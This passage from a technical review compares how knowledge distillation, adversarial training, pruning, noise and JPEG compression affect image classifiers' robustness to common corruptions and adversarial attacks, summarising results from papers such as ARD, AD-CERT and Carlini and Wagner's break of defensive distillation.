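| CelebA-Blond (hair colour and gender) | 83.91 | 84.55 | 85.43 | 84.74 |
| ColorMNIST (colour of digits) | 11.01 | 12.86 | 11.73 | 11.93 |
| Average | 53.8 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

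Plain output matching closes 2.5 points of the 4-point gap between the student and its teacher. Two of the other 15 methods equal its average, and none exceeds it. The contrastive loss scores 55.3 per cent, and the worst method scores 50.4, which is lower than the student scores without distillation.

ColorMNIST has only two categories, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The networks score far lower because they learn to classify by colour, and in the test images the colour usually indicates the wrong category. The teacher also relies on colour, so the student cannot learn a better method from it. With a teacher trained specifically to ignore misleading cues of this kind, the student's accuracy rose only from 10.28 to 11.38 per cent.

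In Zhang and colleagues' averages, plain distillation improves the student on all five datasets, although they conclude at one point that the teacher's knowledge has "the opposite effect" when the images change. Mixup adds 0.2 points to the average, much less than the 3.5 points it added to Medina and colleagues' best student on clean CIFAR-100 images. Simple cropping and flipping adds 0.8 points. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images lowers the average by 11 points.

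The student's architecture makes a large difference too. On PACS, distillation adds 5.1 points for ResNet-18 but only 0.8 for both ResNet-34 and a MobileNet with 0.93 million weights. The effect is slightly negative for two narrow WideResNets.

### Students small enough for a microcontroller

Kaundanya, Cesar and colleagues at Dublin City University tried much smaller students in *Robust Knowledge Distillation for Resource-Constrained Applications*. They trained three on CIFAR-100 with 12 distillation methods and two teachers, then tested them on CIFAR-100-C without further training. They report macro F1, which combines, for each category, the share of the network's answers that are correct and the share of that category's images it identifies, then averages the results across categories. The table shows the contrastive loss with ResNet-110, the smaller teacher. The weights listed are for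 versions with ten categories.

| Student | Weights | Clean, no teacher | Clean, distilled | Corrupted, no teacher | Corrupted, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, half width | 700,000 | 46.14 | 56.25 | 41.60 | 47.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2, one-fifth width | 170,000 | 50.86 | 54.81 | 42.30 | 44.62 |
| MobileNetV2, one-tenth width | 80,000 | 23.72 | 24.17 | 26.61 | 26.39 |

The largest student gains 6.1 points on corrupted images and slightly outscores its teacher, which scores 47.16, while the smallest student gains nothing. Of the 24 combinations of method and teacher, only one raises the score on corrupted images, from 26.61 to 26.71, and the other 23 lower it.

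Kaundanya and colleagues blame the gap in size between teacher and student, measured as the ratio of their weight counts, but their results suggest that the student itself matters more. ShuffleNetV2 gains 0.8 points under corruption from a teacher 42 times its size, while the smallest MobileNetV2 loses 0.2 with a teacher only 21 times its size. With 80,000 weights, that MobileNetV2 may be too small to learn what a teacher could add.

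Something in the training or the clean test probably lowered the clean scores. The smallest student does better on corrupted images than on clean ones, both without a teacher and with nearly every distillation method, which makes little sense if the two tests are otherwise alike. The larger teacher, a ResNet-32x4, has a clean F1 of 68.00, whereas Mansourian and colleagues report 79.42 per cent accuracy for the same design on the same dataset. The two measures should nearly agree because the test set has equal numbers of images per category. Comparing students within one test is therefore safer than subtracting corrupted scores from clean ones.

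At 32 bits each, even the smallest student's weights take up 320 kilobytes, while the small microcontrollers it is intended for have about 256 kilobytes of working memory, according to Kaundanya and colleagues. Storing the weights at 8 bits would reduce them to 80 kilobytes, but the study doesn't test quantized students, so the effect of quantization on their corruption robustness is unknown.

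## Students trained to resist attacks

RichKD's students had a small lead under attack, but nearly the same lead on clean images. Other researchers have used distillation to make networks resist attacks. The first such method hid the gradients that attackers follow but did not correct the network's errors. Later methods train the student on attacked images, which works far better and also affects its performance on JPEG-compressed and brightened images.

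### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave the teacher and student the same architecture, so the student was no smaller. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, softened by a high temperature. They reasoned that an attacker needs large gradients, which let a small change to the image make a big difference to the output. A student trained on softened probabilities should respond more smoothly and so be harder to attack.

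Distillation appeared to make the network much harder to attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, attacks that tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer succeeded 95.89 per cent of the time before distillation and 0.45 per cent after it. On CIFAR-10, their success rate fell from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent. Distillation also shrank the network's gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

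A factor that large suggests a numerical effect. With two categories and a temperature of 20, a student that has learned to output probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047 needs logits of 60 and 0, since dividing them by 20 gives 3 and 0. In normal use the temperature is 1, so the softmax receives the full 60 and 0, and the slope of the loss with respect to the logits is about 10⁻²⁶. If the gap between the logits is twice as large, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope to zero, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Dividing logits of 60 and 0 by 20 brings the slope back to 0.047 without changing which logit is larger, so any altered image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

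In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then succeeded on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images while altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. They conclude that a defensively distilled network is no harder to attack than an unprotected one. In their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, three new attacks succeeded every time on both kinds of network. Images altered to fool one network with high confidence also fooled a defensively distilled one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version, accepts that attackers can evade the original and links the problem to gradient masking. Masking may also partly explain why heavily quantized networks in *RobustMQ* did better under attack but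 worse under corruption.

### Distilling from an adversarially trained teacher

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (ARD), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues first confirmed that ordinary distillation gives no protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 teacher had a clean accuracy of 94.75 per cent and its MobileNetV2 student had 93.53 per cent, but both scored 0.0 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

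They then replaced the teacher with one that had gone through adversarial training. For every batch, their method takes three steps:

1. It attacks the student in its current state with ten steps of PGD, changing each colour value by at most 8/255.
2. It computes the teacher's probabilities for the clean images.
3. It updates the student so that its answers to the attacked images move towards the teacher's answers to the clean ones.

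With p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and δ for the alteration found in the first step, the loss is:

loss = (1 − α) · (cross-entropy of q(x) with the label) + α · T² · KL(p(x)‖q(x + δ))

Ordinary adversarial training would use the label in place of p(x), which, as Melis and colleagues point out, changes the student's target. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's term is lowest when the student's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03. A student trained on the label alone can always lower its loss by widening this gap.

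Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, so the student learns only from the teacher's term. The table shows their results for MobileNetV2 students as percentages. The "plain student" was trained to match the same teacher on clean images only. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between a network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, clean | attacked | Plain student, clean | attacked | ARD student, clean | attacked |
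|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 76.54 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 84.41 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet with TRADES | 84.92 | 56.61 | 85.6 | 21.69 | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.90 | 28.36 | 25.54 | 1.30 | 55.47 | 27.64 |

With the ResNet-18 teacher, the plain student keeps 86 per cent of the teacher's accuracy under attack, although it was trained without attacked images. This is the paper's most surprising result, but it depends heavily on the teacher. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet becomes 8 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on clean images but loses nearly all of the teacher's resistance to attack. On CIFAR-100, giving the label a weight of 5 per cent raises the plain student's clean accuracy from 25.54 to 75.94 per cent and lowers its accuracy under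 attack from 1.30 to 0.02 per cent.

A more recent test casts further doubt on distillation from clean images alone. Melis and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained network into a student of the same architecture and tested both with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the teacher scored 42.48 per cent, the student distilled from clean images scored 0.52 per cent, and a student trained on attacked images scored 41.64 per cent. At 2/255, the clean-image student scored 30.72 per cent, still 41.69 points below its teacher.

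Several differences could explain why one clean-image student kept 38 per cent and another almost nothing. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30, which makes the student match the teacher's logits even for the least likely categories, while Melis and colleagues used 1. The two studies also used different networks and different attacks, and AutoAttack is a stronger test than 20 steps of PGD. Running AutoAttack on the student that kept 38 per cent would show whether its resistance was real. Until then, an engineer who needs attack resistance should not rely on distillation with clean images alone.

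The ARD students did well with every teacher in Goldblum and colleagues' table. The fair baseline is a MobileNetV2 adversarially trained without a teacher. It scores 80.50 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.90 per cent under attack, and the teachers add 3.3 and 3.5 points to the latter. On CIFAR-100 the baseline scores 55.62 and 22.80 per cent, and the teacher adds 4.8 points under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

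The paper also stresses that a student can become more robust than its teacher, as the first row shows. This result reflects the teacher's weakness as much as the method's strength. The ResNet-18 has nearly five times as many weights as the MobileNetV2, yet after adversarial training it is less accurate than the MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher, on both clean and attacked images. The ResNet-18's training may have gone badly. When a MobileNetV2 taught another MobileNetV2, accuracy under attack rose by only 1.05 points.

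The ARD student remained more accurate than the control under PGD with 1,000 steps (49.98 against 46.51 per cent) and with 100 random restarts. It has 5 per cent of the WideResNet's weights and needs 1.4 per cent of its multiplications and additions. ARD and adversarial training each take about 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 for clean-image distillation. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update, also takes about 5 hours. It reaches 37.07 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 23.13 for a similarly accelerated network trained without a teacher.

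### What a certificate guarantees

These scores come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the limit changes the network's prediction for a particular image. It holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. True adversarial robustness lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

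One simple way to look for a proof is interval bound propagation, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an image has two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and the network computes a cat logit of 2a − b and a dog logit of a − b. If each input can change by up to 0.05, a lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and b between 0.25 and 0.35. The cat logit is then at least 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the dog logit is at most 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. The cat logit is always higher, which proves that changes of this size cannot alter the answer.

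If each input can change by 0.2, the same calculation gives a cat logit of at least 0.1 and a dog logit of at most 0.6, so the proof fails. Yet the cat logit is still always higher, because the difference between the two is a, which is at least 0.3. The method can't show this because it allows b to be high in one logit and low in the other at the same time. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A more exact verifier can split the problem into smaller cases, but that may take far too long.

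Melis and colleagues therefore train a student whose answers are easier to prove. Their method, AD-CERT, uses this loss:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(p(x)‖q(x + δ)) + α · (cross-entropy of the worst-case logits)

The first term is the one ARD uses, with a temperature of 1. The second uses interval bound propagation to find the lowest possible logit for the correct category and the highest possible logits for the others. Lowering this term widens the gap that the verifier has to prove. In the paper's tests on Tiny ImageNet, lowering α raised accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed.

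The table gives their results in per cent.

| Dataset and limit | Teacher, clean | attacked | Student, clean | attacked | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

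For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's true robustness must lie between 65.08 and 68.39 per cent. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero, but they tried only ten images per teacher, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. With ten failures in ten attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about a quarter. The failures mainly show that proofs for such networks take a long time.

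At the larger limit, the student loses nearly 20 points of clean accuracy. The teacher adds little certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, which combines adversarial training with interval bounds and has no teacher, reaches 64.41, 35.41 and 27.73 per cent on the last three rows, only 0.4 to 0.7 points below AD-CERT. The teacher's benefit is clearer in clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which rises from 35.97 to 40.06 per cent. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet, a network with a special architecture, reaches 40.39 per cent certified accuracy, considerably higher than either method. AD-CERT's teachers and students have the same architecture, so much smaller students were not tested.

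A certificate covers one image and one limit on how much each pixel can change. The mildest brightness corruption in CIFAR-10-C adds 0.05 to a pixel's value, or about 13 of the 255 levels, which exceeds the largest limit that Melis and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Their certificates therefore do not cover these brightened images, or JPEG compression that changes any pixel by more than the limit.

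### Pruned networks under attack

In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed studies of how pruning affects a network's resistance to attacks and found contradictory results. Wang and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, pruned networks did worse than the originals under FGSM, and neither withstood PGD. Guo and colleagues found that moderate sparsity made networks more robust, and Jordao and Pedrini found that removing filters or layers did too.

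According to the review, the positive evidence is more extensive, but neither of the two positive studies includes PGD results. Jordao and Pedrini relied largely on FGSM, a weak attack. Guo and colleagues also used a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, so their result deserves more weight. Wang and colleagues' paper remained unpublished because its experiments were not thorough enough. These studies do not settle the effect of pruning alone.

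Pavlitska and colleagues find that studies agree more about networks that combine pruning with adversarial training. Moderate pruning preserves or even improves resistance to attacks. Beyond some sparsity, accuracy under attack falls before clean accuracy does, so an engineer who watches only clean accuracy will prune too far. Retraining after pruning matters a great deal. Two of the reviewed studies also found that pruned networks resist attacks better than small networks of about the same size. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the same advantage under common corruptions.

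For quantization without adversarial training, the review again reports one positive and one negative result. It doesn't cover distillation.

### Adversarial training and each corruption

Adversarial training makes some corruptions less harmful and others more harmful. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent. The first pair of columns comes from Yin and colleagues, who used a WideResNet. The others come from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), for which Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18s with several L2 limits. The two studies average over slightly different sets of 15 corruptions.

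| Corruption | WideResNet, ordinary | adversarial | ResNet-18, ordinary | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | 79.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
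| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 77.3 | 81.0 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

In every adversarially trained network, accuracy rises on JPEG-compressed images and falls on brightened ones. The fall on brightened images mostly reflects lower accuracy on clean images. The WideResNet loses 9.0 points on clean images and 7.9 on brightened ones, and the ResNet-18 at ε = 0.1 loses 1.5 and 1.3. Adversarial training therefore seems to make these networks worse classifiers in general, rather than more sensitive to brightening. However, the same ResNet-18 loses 11 points on foggy images, far more than on clean ones, so the training does make it less robust to fog.

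The WideResNet's mean accuracy improves by nearly 4 points, but its mCE is 108, which is worse by this measure than the ordinary network's reference score of 100. Its error on brightened images grows from 5.1 to 13.0 per cent, a corruption error of 255, while its corruption error under JPEG compression falls only from 100 to 73.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. In their Fourier test, adversarial training had much the same effect as training on noise, making the network more robust to fine patterns and slightly less robust to the coarsest ones. In another experiment that supports this explanation, they put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network that had not been adversarially trained. Accuracy rose from 80.1 to 84.1 per cent under JPEG compression, but fell from 90.0 to 81.9 under fog and from 82.3 to 69.2 under low contrast.

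The limit that works best against corruptions is much smaller than the one usually used against attacks. An L2 limit of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by less than half a level. Kireev and colleagues found that an L-infinity limit of 1/255 gave a mean accuracy under corruption of 82.7 per cent, while 8/255 gave 73.8, slightly below the ordinary network's 74.5. They chose the limits using the test corruptions, which could inflate the results, but choosing them using the four extra corruptions gave the same limits on CIFAR-10.

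This helps reconcile earlier findings. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that regular adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier tests used publicly available networks without adjusting the limit. Even with the best limit, though, they found that adversarial training helped little on larger photographs, and it was more useful as a supplement to augmented images than as a substitute for them. On 100 ImageNet categories, it raised mean accuracy under corruption from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent, while AugMix alone reached 52.3. AugMix combined with their own variant of adversarial training, which also alters activations inside the network, reached 54.8.

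Goldblum and colleagues did not test their students on corrupted images. They trained the students at 8/255, the limit at which Kireev and colleagues saw no average gain, so the students probably share the weakness under fog. They are also likely to be less accurate than ordinary students on brightened images, because the best ARD student in the table has a clean accuracy of 82.63 per cent, about 11 points below the ordinarily distilled MobileNetV2, and brightening lowers the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR networks by only a point or two. Testing both students on CIFAR-10-C would require no new training.

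### Noise in distillation

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness with Noisy Collaboration in Knowledge Distillation*, measured both kinds of robustness on the same students. Their teacher is a WideResNet with 2.2 million weights, and their student is a WideResNet with 0.7 million. They trained each model five times on CIFAR-10.

In one of their methods, soft randomization, the teacher receives the clean image and the student receives a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This requires no search for harmful alterations, so training takes much less computation than ARD. Of the images that a student classifies correctly when clean, the table shows the percentage it still classifies correctly after corruption.

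| σ | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8 | 79.9 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.05 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 59.1 | 83.9 |
| 0.1 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 66.1 | 51.5 | 86.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 87.0 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 85.1 |

As with adversarial training, the students become much more robust to JPEG compression, slightly less robust to brightening and far less robust to fog and low contrast. The measure leaves out images that the student already gets wrong, so it hides the fall in clean accuracy from 94.28 per cent at σ = 0 to 92.57 per cent at σ = 0.05. Multiplying clean accuracy by the shares in the table gives an approximate accuracy under JPEG compression of 75 per cent at σ = 0 and 86 per cent at σ = 0.05. Under brightening, the figures are 92 and 90 per cent. This would be a good trade-off for a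 camera that produces heavily compressed photographs in clear weather.

Under a 20-step PGD attack, the student trained on noise with σ = 0.05 scored 16.75 per cent, while a network of the same size trained on the same noise without a teacher scored 0.41 per cent. The teacher therefore seems to make a large difference, although it was not trained to resist attacks. But the attack was poorly tuned, because its steps of 0.03 were almost as large as the total perturbation limit of 0.031, which left little room for fine adjustments. A better-tuned attack would probably lower the student's score.

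Another experiment by Arani and colleagues gives more direct evidence of this problem. They trained a teacher on partly wrong labels, then distilled it into a student. With half the labels wrong, the student's accuracy under attack rose from 0.15 to 11.41 per cent, while its clean accuracy fell only from 94.28 to 93.96 per cent and its average corruption robustness stayed about the same. However, the student scored 22.10 per cent against 10 steps of PGD, 15.40 against 15 and 11.41 against 20, so its accuracy was still falling when the test stopped. As with defensive distillation, the student was never trained on attacked images, and without a stronger attack it is unclear how much of the resistance is real.

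### JPEG compression as a defence

Several researchers have proposed protecting classifiers by saving every incoming picture as a JPEG. Attacks on ordinary networks often add faint, fine patterns, which the compression should remove while leaving the object recognizable. This can work against an attacker who doesn't expect it. But Yin and colleagues point out that ordinary networks are also sensitive to coarser patterns, so an attacker who knows about the compression can search for changes that survive it. The attacks on their adversarially trained network already consisted mostly of coarser, lower-frequency patterns.

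For the same reason, good accuracy on JPEG images isn't evidence that a classifier resists attacks. Unlike an attacker, a JPEG encoder doesn't search for the classifier's weaknesses. In *RobustMQ*, the full-precision ResNet-18 classified nearly half of the JPEG-compressed photographs correctly but almost none in the worst case under attack.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to JPEG compression can move in opposite directions. In a third experiment, Arani and colleagues randomly switched off half of the teacher's hidden units during distillation. The student's score under JPEG compression rose from 79.9 to 83.1 per cent, but its accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 0.15 to 0.01. Kireev and colleagues' network trained against alterations of size 1 is 8.7 points less accurate on JPEG images than their network trained against alterations of size 0.1.
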